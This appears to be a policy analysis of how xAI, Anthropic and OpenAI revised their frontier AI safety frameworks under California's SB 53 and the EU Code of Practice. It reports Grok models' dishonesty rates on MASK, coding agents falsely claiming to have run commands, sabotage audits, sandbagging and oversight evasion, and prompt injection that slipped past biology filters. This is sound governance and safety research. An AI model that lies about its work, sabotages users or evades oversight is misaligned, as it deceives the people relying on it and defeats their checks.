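| Monitoring for critical incidents through internal testing, automated alerts and public comments on X | Item 8 | Tightening |
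| Periodic audits by risk owners, the staff responsible for particular risks | Item 9 | Tightening |
| Review of risks such as oversight evasion before extensive internal use | Items 4 and 10 | Tightening |
| Statement that the framework complies with SB 53 | None | No change in duties |

The new definition is the hardest change to classify. In August, xAI had focused on requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of mass death or damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. The statutory definition lowers the threshold from 100 deaths to 50, counts serious injuries, and adds cases in which a model escapes its developer's control. But it requires a "material" risk, arguably a higher bar than a non-trivial one, and omits cyberattacks that a person directs. xAI still promised heightened safeguards for requests that could lead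 to major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so the omission narrowed its stated focus more than the range of risks it covered.

Most of the other additions are a sentence long. xAI's only statement on internal use is that "we review catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout". It didn't say who does the review, what evidence they consider or what result would stop the rollout. xAI's risk owners are responsible both for reducing the risks and for auditing whether the company follows the framework, so they check their own work. One sentence on each subject may well be enough to comply with SB 53, since it requires developers only to describe their approach.

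xAI left some items to the old text. It already had release criteria for item 2, safeguards for item 3, and references to outside testers and experts for item 5. It added nothing on the second half of item 6, which asks how a developer decides that a modified model has changed enough to need a new public report.

SB 53 affected xAI's framework most by giving legal force to the two numerical criteria, which xAI hadn't edited. The criteria had been voluntary in August 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. However, the framework kept its clause on expected benefits, so xAI could have argued that releasing a model that failed a criterion was consistent with the framework.

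### June 2026: a new text built on the Code

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before EU enforcement began. xAI kept some passages from December but replaced the structure around them.

The evidence that the Code prompted this revision is as strong as in Microsoft's case. In two footnotes, xAI credits the Code for its terminology and its four main risk domains, which are the four the Code names. Its main headings follow the order of those in the example framework that METR (2025) based on the Code: risk identification, risk analysis, the decision on whether a risk is acceptable, safety mitigations and security mitigations. One of xAI's steps for identifying risks is "analysing relevant characteristics", a phrase the Future of Life Institute also uses in setting out Measure 2.1 of the Code. The passages that follow the Code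 use the British spellings "analysing" and "modelling", although xAI is an American company and writes "analyzing" and "characterize" elsewhere in the document.

The new text broadens several of xAI's duties. xAI promises to fully assess its frontier models at least once a year. It may run smaller evaluations in between, for instance when it updates a model, after a serious incident, or when its own use of a model materially increases risk. It also adopts the central rule of Measure 4.2, under which it will develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. The earlier criteria applied only to deployment.

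xAI also changed its position on cyberattacks. Until June it had described its models as less able than human professionals and relied on refusals. It now acknowledges that frontier models with access to tools can give attackers meaningful help, and it adds filters and monitoring to the refusal training. The Code names cyber offence as a risk, but this passage may owe more to the models' progress than to the law. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, xAI's models went from 43% with Grok 4 to 53% with Grok 4.20, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

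| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Malicious use and loss of control | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Tightening |
| Full risk assessment | No fixed interval | At least once a year | Tightening |
| Decisions that depend on acceptable risk | Deployment | Development, release and use | Tightening |
| Expected benefits may outweigh a benchmark result | Yes | Clause removed | Tightening |
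| Limit on restricted biology and chemistry answers | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No number | Loosening |
| Limit on dishonesty | Below 1 in 2 on MASK | No number | Loosening |
| Benchmarks | Six named | None named | Loosening |
| Outside experts on biological and chemical risks | SecureBio, NIST, RAND and EBRC named | None named | Slight loosening |
| Requests that trigger heightened safeguards | Those posing a non-trivial risk of mass violence or major cyberattack | Those showing intent to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction | Loosening |
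| Security | Sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor | A documented goal that also covers insiders and state-sponsored actors | Mixed |
| Anonymous reporting by employees | Allowed, with protection from retaliation | "Employee escalation" only | Loosening |
| Internal use | Specific review of oversight evasion before wide use | General rule that risks of use must be acceptable | Mixed |
| Checks that staff follow the framework | Periodic audits by risk owners | Legal and compliance reviews | Slight loosening |
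| Incidents | xAI "may" notify law enforcement | xAI "will" report where the law requires it | Mixed |
| Statement of compliance with SB 53 | Yes | No | No change in duties |

In June, xAI dropped its December claim that its security was "sufficient" to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information, although its security goal now looks stricter because it names stronger attackers. xAI promised to keep a document that identifies the attackers its measures are designed to stop, but didn't publish it. It also added that its practices follow NIST 800-171, a recognised American security standard, and that SOC 2 evaluations support them.

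The June change to what triggers heightened safeguards may matter more in daily use. Earlier versions based the trigger on what a request could lead to, while the June version bases it on the user's apparent intent. If someone asks for a dangerous laboratory procedure without giving a reason, the danger is the same as before, but there is less evidence of intent. xAI also removed its list of steps towards a biological weapon that its models won't help with, such as getting around controls on restricted supplies. Without the list, outsiders can't tell which requests the filters should block.

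Two other deletions from the December text count as tightening. xAI removed the clause on expected benefits, so it can no longer cite it to justify releasing a model with a poor result. It also removed a permission for vetted users, such as safety auditors and large business customers, to get answers to dangerous requests. xAI still says it may reserve a model's full functionality for trusted parties, so it may go on giving such users more access.

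### What replaced the numerical limits

xAI didn't have to remove the two numbers to comply with the Code, since Measure 4.1 requires measurable risk tiers. In the June text, xAI says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" and considers whether a model has reached "a threshold", but it doesn't state any tier or threshold. It also says the final decision reflects an overall judgment of all the evidence. A company can reasonably weigh several kinds of evidence rather than rely on one imperfect benchmark, but without published limits, outsiders can't tell when its judgment is wrong.

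The Code may still have made the deletion easier, because it lets a signatory publish only a summary. xAI doesn't describe the June document as a summary, but if it is one, that would explain why the tiers are missing, along with xAI's forecast of when it will reach a higher tier.

A summary doesn't satisfy SB 53. The June text fits the statute's list less well than the December text did, and xAI marks no redactions in it. It refers to thresholds without describing how xAI defines them (item 2), and it doesn't describe how outside parties assess catastrophic risk (item 5). On internal use (item 10), it has only the general rule on acceptable risk. xAI may still rely on the December text for California, although it gave both documents the same title and gave the newer one an effective date.

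SB 53 requires a developer to justify material modifications to its framework, and removing both numerical release criteria probably counts as material. xAI gives no reasons for the deletions in the June document and includes no changelog, though it may have published its reasons elsewhere.

In June 2026 xAI also removed two assurances to employees. In the December 2025 framework, it had said that staff could report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation, and had mentioned whistleblower protections for staff who warn government agencies of an imminent threat. In the June version, xAI lists "employee escalation" among the ways it learns of incidents, and includes anonymous reporting channels among the things that monitoring after a release "may" involve. Employees can no longer cite the framework as a promise from xAI, but any legal protections they have don't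 depend on the removed passages.

### How the MASK criterion fared

MASK tests honesty by giving a model a reason to lie about a fact, asking separately what it believes, and comparing the answers. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a set of 1,000 such questions. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Questions on which it has no consistent belief count in the total but never as lies, so a model could lie on more than half of the questions where it had a consistent belief and still meet the limit of 1 in 2.

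| Model | Model card | Dishonesty rate | xAI's published limit at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Below 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Before mid-November 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 49% Thinking, 46% Non-Thinking | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27% in single-agent mode | Below 50%, with SB 53 in force |
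| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67%, with new grading | None |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 1.90%, with new grading | None |

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), last updated six days after the August framework, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a coding model, which exceeds the framework's limit. xAI acknowledged that this was higher than Grok 4's rate but didn't mention the framework or its limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises xAI for not directly acknowledging the breach.

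xAI suggested that its safety training was partly responsible, because it teaches the model to answer every query that doesn't clearly show a prohibited intent. It said that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns", since it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant. It also judged the overall risk low because the model was weaker than Grok 4 at dangerous tasks in biology, chemistry and hacking.

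This defence has some merit, because xAI ran MASK without the software that normally connects the model to a programmer's files and tools, so the test didn't reproduce the model's intended use. But xAI's framework made no exception for coding models. xAI also wrote in the same model card that people could use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general-purpose chat model, and gave this as its reason for running most of the Grok 4 tests on the model.

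Honesty also matters in coding, because a model that lies about its work could leave a programmer with software that nobody has fixed or tested. Writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, Gallagher says in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own. xAI later built an internal benchmark, described in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), that checks whether a coding agent claims to have made edits or run commands when it hasn't.

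xAI could have cited the clause on expected benefits to defend the release, but it didn't do so in the model card. No regulator could have penalised it at that point either, because SB 53 was not yet in force and the EU had not begun enforcement.

Grok 4 Fast probably also breached xAI's limit on dishonesty. Microsoft's model catalogue page, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, gives a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. These figures come from a distributor's summary. xAI's limit had no exception for a model's faster, non-reasoning mode. This case has had less attention than Grok Code Fast 1.

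Grok 4.1 narrowly met the limit. xAI's model card reports dishonesty rates of 49% for the Thinking version, which reasons before it answers, and 46% for the Non-Thinking version, though Gallagher calls the 49% an honesty rate. With 1,000 questions, the 49% figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could easily have been above 50%. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for such uncertainty, but xAI's criterion had none. xAI wrote that honesty training had lowered the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies, but both versions lied more often than Grok 4.

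The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that xAI's effort to make Grok 4.1 more empathetic may have made it more eager to please. The rate of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistake, rose in xAI's test from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% and 23% for the two versions of Grok 4.1. The framework listed sycophancy as a behaviour to measure but set no limit on it.

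By the time xAI released Grok 4.20, SB 53 required the company to follow its December framework. xAI reported a rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK, well within the framework's limit. It offered the model in single-agent and multi-agent modes but gave a figure only for the first. It said that in multi-agent mode, MASK's instructions interfere with the separate agents' own instructions. That may be a sound technical reason, but the December criterion applied to deployment in general, and xAI published no evidence that the multi-agent mode met it.

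Two weeks after the June framework took effect, xAI described the MASK result for Grok 4.5 as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". It had also changed the grading so that an answer doesn't count as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, and it calls the new version MASK-Rectified. This may be fairer, since an actor's false lines aren't lies, but the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. The fall from 27% to 0.67% could reflect a more honest model, the more lenient grading, or both. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives 1.90% on the regraded test, nearly three times the rate for Grok 4.5.

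### The biology limit and the newer model cards

There is less evidence about the limit for biology and chemistry. In November 2025 xAI reported that its input filter, which screens requests before they reach the model, missed 3% of restricted biology queries and none of the chemistry ones, both within the limit of 1 in 20. When testers disguised the requests with prompt injection, which adds text meant to override the safeguards, the filter missed 20% of the biology queries and 12% of the chemistry ones. The limit was on how often the model answered, and the model might have refused some of the requests that the filter missed, so its answer rate could have been lower than these figures. xAI had also never said whether the limit applied to disguised requests.

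In April 2026, when the limit was already enforceable in California, xAI wrote that the filter refused "almost all direct requests" for such knowledge but gave no figure. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether Grok 4.20, the first of these models released after SB 53 took effect, met the criterion.

xAI probably didn't drop the limits in June because its newer models would have failed them. With all safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology queries and 96.7% of chemistry ones, and Grok 4.6 refused all of both. The queries may differ from the set that xAI built with SecureBio, but on these results both models would have met the old limit. They would have met the MASK limit too, at least under the new grading. The deletion matters more for later models, because xAI can now release one with worse results without breaking a published number.

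In August 2025 and again in December, xAI said it planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. It didn't publish any, and results on some benchmarks without thresholds got worse. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks such as fraud, the compliance rate rose from 14% for Grok 4.1 Thinking to 30% for Grok 4.20. On AgentDojo, which tests whether an attacker can hijack a model that is using tools, the attack success rate rose from 5% to 33%. xAI concluded that, with its safeguards, Grok 4.20 didn't pose significantly more risk than earlier models.

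Although the June framework has a wider scope, xAI hasn't published wider testing so far. The framework made harmful manipulation one of its four main risk domains, but xAI was already testing for it. In April, xAI reported how often Grok 4.20 could trick another model into saying a codeword, a test it called "particularly simple" and had also run on Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. xAI reports no manipulation test in the model cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, both issued after the framework took effect. It also leaves out the automated audit it had published for Grok 4.20, which checked whether the model would sabotage its users or xAI. The company may have run both tests and given the results only to the AI Office.

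In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI says the model is below the "FAIF safety thresholds" for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, which it says the framework defines. The June framework doesn't include those thresholds, so readers can't check the claim. Without its safeguards, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on VCT, about three times the expert average xAI cited in its first draft.

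## What did Anthropic put in its compliance framework, and what did it leave in its voluntary policy?

xAI put its own promises and its answers to both laws in a single document. Anthropic uses two. SB 53 obliges it to follow its Frontier Compliance Framework of 19 December 2025, while its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) remains voluntary. OpenAI later adopted a similar pair. Less than ten weeks after publishing the compliance framework, Anthropic dropped the RSP's best-known commitment, which was not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

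### The policy in force when Anthropic signed the Code

Anthropic announced on 21 July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It didn't revise the RSP to match. Its online version history (Anthropic, 2026) lists nothing between version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, and version 3.0, of 24 February 2026. Version 2.2 was therefore in force when the Code's duties began, when Newsom signed SB 53 and when SB 53 took effect.

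Version 2.2 consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists five thresholds:

- CBRN-3, help for novices in making CBRN weapons;
- CBRN-4, a substantial boost to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state;
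- AI R&D-4, the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic";
- AI R&D-5, the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically;
- a checkpoint for autonomous abilities, which led to further testing rather than directly to stronger safeguards.

Anthropic could keep its existing safeguards only if it made the case that a model was far enough from the next threshold. It repeated the full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in algorithms, or after six months of improvements made after training. In May 2025 it could no longer show that the risk from novices was low, so it activated ASL-3. It had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

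The pause commitment applied if the safeguards weren't ready. In a passage that Williams and Freund quote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic called the RSP a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". But in a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then press the US government to act.

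RSP 2.2 fitted the Code poorly. The Code names cyber offence and harmful manipulation, but RSP 2.2 had no threshold for either, though Anthropic was assessing cyber offence. The only change in version 2.2 was to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that misuse was more likely to come from many users getting round a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the weights. Two months later, however, the Code required signatories to name insiders in their security goal. Anthropic may have given the AI Office a separate document in 2025, since the Code doesn't always require a public one.

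### What the compliance framework covers

When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it said the document describes how the company assesses and mitigates risks from cyber offence, CBRN weapons, and AI sabotage and loss of control. The framework also sets out tiers for rating models in these areas, and covers how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. These subjects match items in SB 53's list.

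Anthropic has since replaced the December text. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, found only version 2, dated 24 July 2026, on Anthropic's portal. The main official evidence of what the first compliance framework contained is therefore Anthropic's December description and the changelog in version 2. By contrast, Anthropic still publishes every version of the voluntary RSP, some with the changes marked.

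Anthropic appears to have written the framework for the Code as well, since the changelog refers to "all four systemic risk categories" and "systemic risk" is the EU's term. Anthropic had named three areas in December, so the fourth is probably harmful manipulation, the remaining risk that the Code requires signatories to consider.

| Subject | RSP 2.2 | Compliance framework, as Anthropic has described it |
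|---|---|---|
| Risks | CBRN weapons and automated AI research | Cyber offence, CBRN weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and a fourth category |
| Thresholds | Four thresholds and a checkpoint, defined in words | Tiers in each category, such as "Automated R&D" |
| Safeguards at each threshold | "Required Safeguards" | "explains our approach to mitigations" |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Not to train or deploy, with an escape clause | No rule mentioned |
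| Outside review | Expert input on assessments of capabilities and safeguards | Not mentioned |
| Internal use | Access controls and monitoring required under ASL-3 | Not mentioned |
| Security of weights | ASL-3 standard, excluding sophisticated insiders | Covered, with no standard mentioned |
| Legal force | None | Enforceable under SB 53 |

Anthropic's announcement was short, so a subject it left out may still be in the framework. SB 53 requires the framework to describe outside assessment and internal use, so Anthropic presumably included both. The law doesn't require a pause rule, so there is less reason to assume the framework includes one.

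### Does the compliance framework bind Anthropic to anything?

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, argues that the compliance framework defines risk tiers but attaches "no binding mitigations" to them. She says the legally binding framework is "vague and discretionary", and that Anthropic's detailed voluntary policy has no legal force.

Anthropic's wording gives the charge some support. Under RSP 2.2, reaching a threshold "required" safeguards. Anthropic says the compliance framework "describes", "lays out" and "explains", and it has not said publicly that it must do anything in particular when a model reaches a tier. SB 53 also requires only a description.

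A description can still bind Anthropic, because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework. If Anthropic wrote that it filters requests about biological weapons, it couldn't stop filtering them without first revising the text. Writing that it "may" use filters would commit it to nothing. "No binding mitigations" would therefore be too strong if even a few of the descriptions are definite. Gallagher's narrower point, that the framework doesn't tie particular safeguards to particular tiers, is more plausible. If that is right, Anthropic would not be in breach of SB 53, but the Code requires a framework to state the mitigations for each tier, so Anthropic would comply with the Code only if the AI Office held a fuller version.

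Anthropic keeps two documents because the RSP reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a more specific reason. The RSP uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, whereas SB 53's definition starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic wanted the RSP to focus on the larger dangers and to deal with statutory definitions elsewhere.

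This is a good reason to define the risks separately, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic left its strongest promise out of the binding document, since SB 53 lets a developer promise more than the statute requires. Three months earlier, in September 2025, Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, cited the RSP as an example of the practices that SB 53 would "formalize", and said that developers would "be publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks". A reader could reasonably have expected from this that the RSP itself would become enforceable.

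### The February 2026 rewrite

RSP 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. For most of the more dangerous capabilities, the stricter demands are now in the recommendations, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One recommendation is that developers should have security at roughly RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop theft by states, if their models could help moderately resourced, expert-backed teams make novel chemical or biological weapons.

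Anthropic's own plans are more modest. It will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, and extend them to more kinds of request if a model could help create novel weapons. If its models could sabotage the work of an organisation that relies on them, it will publish a description of what the models can do, how they tend to behave, and how it monitors them.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both limited to "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

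1. Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

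Neither covers the situation Anthropic says it worries about, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor has adopted at similar or lower cost, but it does not promise to delay while it does so.

In return, Anthropic added three duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, and internal models that pose significant extra risk. The report must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic defends a decision partly by arguing that other developers' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

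Anthropic must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It calls these goals "not hard commitments" and may change them, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. By April 2026 it had completed two of the goals, one of which was to launch experimental security projects.

The third duty, external review, applies only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has made significant redactions. An outside reviewer must then examine the report and publish comments. Anthropic (2026) said in February that none of its models yet required such a review, although it was running pilots.

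### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published the same day. He wrote that the revision was "first and foremost" about "learning from design flaws", and that neither high risk from current models nor a recent loss of hope in regulation had prompted it. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, since before the final Code appeared and before SB 53 became law, which is good evidence that neither was the original cause.

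Karnofsky thought the old RSP had worked well at ASL-3. Researchers prioritized filters for dangerous requests largely because the policy put pressure on them, and many teams had to cooperate to deploy them. But Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 within two years, and the old RSP implied that those levels would require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting models so severely that the effect would be similar. He didn't think Anthropic should do either alone.

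He also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else to act, because a developer may go a long time without being able to show that a model is either safe or dangerous. Pausing during that time might look like a false alarm. Anthropic, for example, had activated ASL-3 because it couldn't rule out the risk. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

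The thresholds also affected how Anthropic judged its own models. Karnofsky, quoted by Gallagher, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, RSP 3.0 removed that threshold. A critic could object that Anthropic dropped the threshold just as a model approached it. Anthropic could answer that it had already published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to reach the threshold, and that Risk Reports make this kind of analysis routine.

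Anthropic's official explanation refers to politics more than Karnofsky's does. It gives three causes: uncertainty about whether models have crossed thresholds, "an anti-regulatory political climate", and higher-level requirements that one company can hardly meet alone. On this account, the problem was too little law. Anthropic cites SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Code as successes that the RSP helped bring about, and says it addresses their requirements through documents including the compliance framework.

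The laws may still have influenced what Anthropic added. Williams and Freund note that Risk Reports contain broadly the information required in SB 53's quarterly summaries on internal use and in the Code's reports to the AI Office. Anthropic also says that publishing non-binding goals "borrows from" the approach it had advocated for legislation. But it traces the Risk Reports to a May 2025 report on its safeguards, which came out before either law was final, so the overlap is only weak evidence that the laws prompted them.

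SB 53 may have influenced the rewrite less directly. Once the law was in force, a pause commitment in the compliance framework would have exposed Anthropic to penalties, but the same commitment in the RSP did not. Because the compliance framework was a separate document, Anthropic could rewrite the RSP without reducing what California could enforce. Nobody at Anthropic has given this as a reason, and Karnofsky's account explains the rewrite without it.

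### Was the change an improvement?

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI but giving their own views, reacted badly to the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators, but a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits high risk and defends the deployment anyway won't have the same effect.

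They also give the loss less weight because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and because the escape clause made the promise conditional. Anthropic makes the old commitment sound stronger in RSP 3.0, which says the earlier policy committed it to reducing risk to acceptable levels "without regard to" what other developers did. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

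The disagreement is partly about Anthropic's default safeguards. RSP 2.2 started with strict safeguards and let Anthropic relax them if competitors were careless, whereas RSP 3.0 starts with weaker safeguards that Anthropic strengthens if competitors are careful or far behind. The two policies could in theory lead to the same safeguards. But in practice, Anthropic used to have to justify departing from strict safeguards, and now outsiders have to show that the conditions for strict safeguards exist. This makes the new policy looser, even if the old escape clause was broad.

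Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They suggest that Anthropic could have bound itself in less burdensome ways, such as setting minimum staffing for its safety goals or requiring board approval before it deploys models above a certain level. They also argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for strong regulation. In a later policy proposal, Anthropic said Congress should not override state laws unless it enacts a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the measures in the proposal.

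### Could SB 53 have protected the commitment?

In December, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 formalises existing transparency practices and so "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later", even if models become more capable or competition intensifies. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment 67 days later, citing competition as the main reason.

The December claim is literally correct if "these commitments" means the practices Anthropic had just mentioned, such as publishing a framework and reporting on new models, both of which it still does. Anthropic was also open about dropping the pause commitment, and published its reasons the same day. But a reader could easily have thought the claim covered the substance of the RSP, which Anthropic had described two paragraphs earlier and which SB 53 did not protect.

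The table compares the commitments Anthropic dropped or weakened in RSP 3.0 with what it has said about the compliance framework. "No sign" means that neither the December description nor the changelog mentions the commitment.

| What RSP 2.2 contained | What RSP 3.0 did with it | In the compliance framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Kept only for two situations that depend on competitors | No sign |
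| Stronger security at higher thresholds | Moved to industry recommendations | No sign |
| Written case, at AI R&D-4, that risks from misaligned models are acceptable | Moved to industry recommendations, at a higher threshold | No sign |
| Two thresholds for AI research | Replaced by one, near the higher of the two | A tier for automated research |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Removed | Yes |
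| Cyber operations, under assessment | Removed | Yes |

The pause commitment was probably never in the compliance framework. Gallagher found no binding mitigations there, and a promise to pause if mitigations were missing would have been one of the strongest possible. After February, Anthropic recorded small terminology corrections in the changelog but no deletion of the commitment. If the commitment had been in the framework, SB 53 would have penalised Anthropic for breaking it but not for withdrawing it with a published justification.

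The laws kept cyber offence and radiological and nuclear weapons in Anthropic's documents. After February 2026, the compliance framework covered these risks, but the voluntary policy, which Anthropic wrote to express its own view of best practice, no longer did.

The Code may also preserve a rule similar to the one Anthropic dropped. Anthropic remains a signatory, so regardless of the RSP, Measure 4.2 forbids it to proceed with a model unless it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. In April 2026, when Anthropic was discussing its unreleased cybersecurity models with the Commission, a Commission spokesman said that the Code's obligation covers risks from services that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). But Anthropic sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, and the public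 can't check them unless Anthropic publishes them.

### How the later versions changed both documents

Anthropic revised its compliance framework six days after it rewrote the RSP, and its later revisions to the framework also followed changes to the RSP.

| RSP | Compliance framework |
|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | 1.1, 2 March: tiers revised in all four risk categories |
| 3.1, 2 April; 3.2, 29 April; 3.3, 26 May | 1.2, 8 June: thresholds revised for automated research and novel chemical or biological weapons |
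| 3.4, 8 July | 2, 24 July: threshold for automated research revised again |

The March revision may be the most important, because it changed every set of tiers when the framework was less than three months old. *Silent Revision* reproduces the changelog entry, which gives the purpose as "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". As a justification under SB 53, this would give outsiders very little information, since the entry doesn't show whether the tiers became easier or harder to reach.

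In version 3.1 of the RSP, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider" pausing in situations its commitments don't cover. This doesn't commit it to anything, and Anthropic itself called the change a clarification. Version 3.2 tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

Version 3.3 made the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. Previously, a model met it by significantly helping a moderately resourced, expert-backed team to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The damage now need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must also be able to replace the expertise of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

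The threshold for automated research changed most. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model meets it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

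Anthropic also specified in version 3.4 that the second test looks at the actual pace of progress. If progress would have slowed sharply without AI models doing research, but their work keeps it at its usual rate, the models don't meet the test, even though they contribute a great deal. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress gives little sign of that. The clarification still narrows the test, and the same threshold determines when Anthropic must obtain an external review and when its two remaining promises to delay can apply.

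Under version 3.4, Anthropic must also now disclose, at least in general terms, where it has redacted a public Risk Report. But it no longer has to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance; showing it to at least 200 employees is enough.

Sixteen days after version 3.4 of the RSP took effect, Anthropic revised the matching tier in its compliance framework, citing the change to the RSP. The fuller explanation is in the RSP's changelog. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold in its voluntary policy first, then updates the document that California can enforce.

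## What did OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework add to its Preparedness Framework?

OpenAI, like Anthropic, keeps a safety framework for legal compliance and a separate voluntary one. It published the compliance framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The voluntary one, the Preparedness Framework, is older than both the Code and SB 53.

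### The Preparedness Framework of April 2025

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm. OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI closely tracks a capability if it could cause such harm in a way that is plausible, measurable, not possible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

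Three capabilities met these conditions in April 2025: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). OpenAI listed five others for further study, without thresholds: long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction), sandbagging (behaving differently in safety tests than in real use), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

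Each tracked capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates an unprecedented danger, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI must not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

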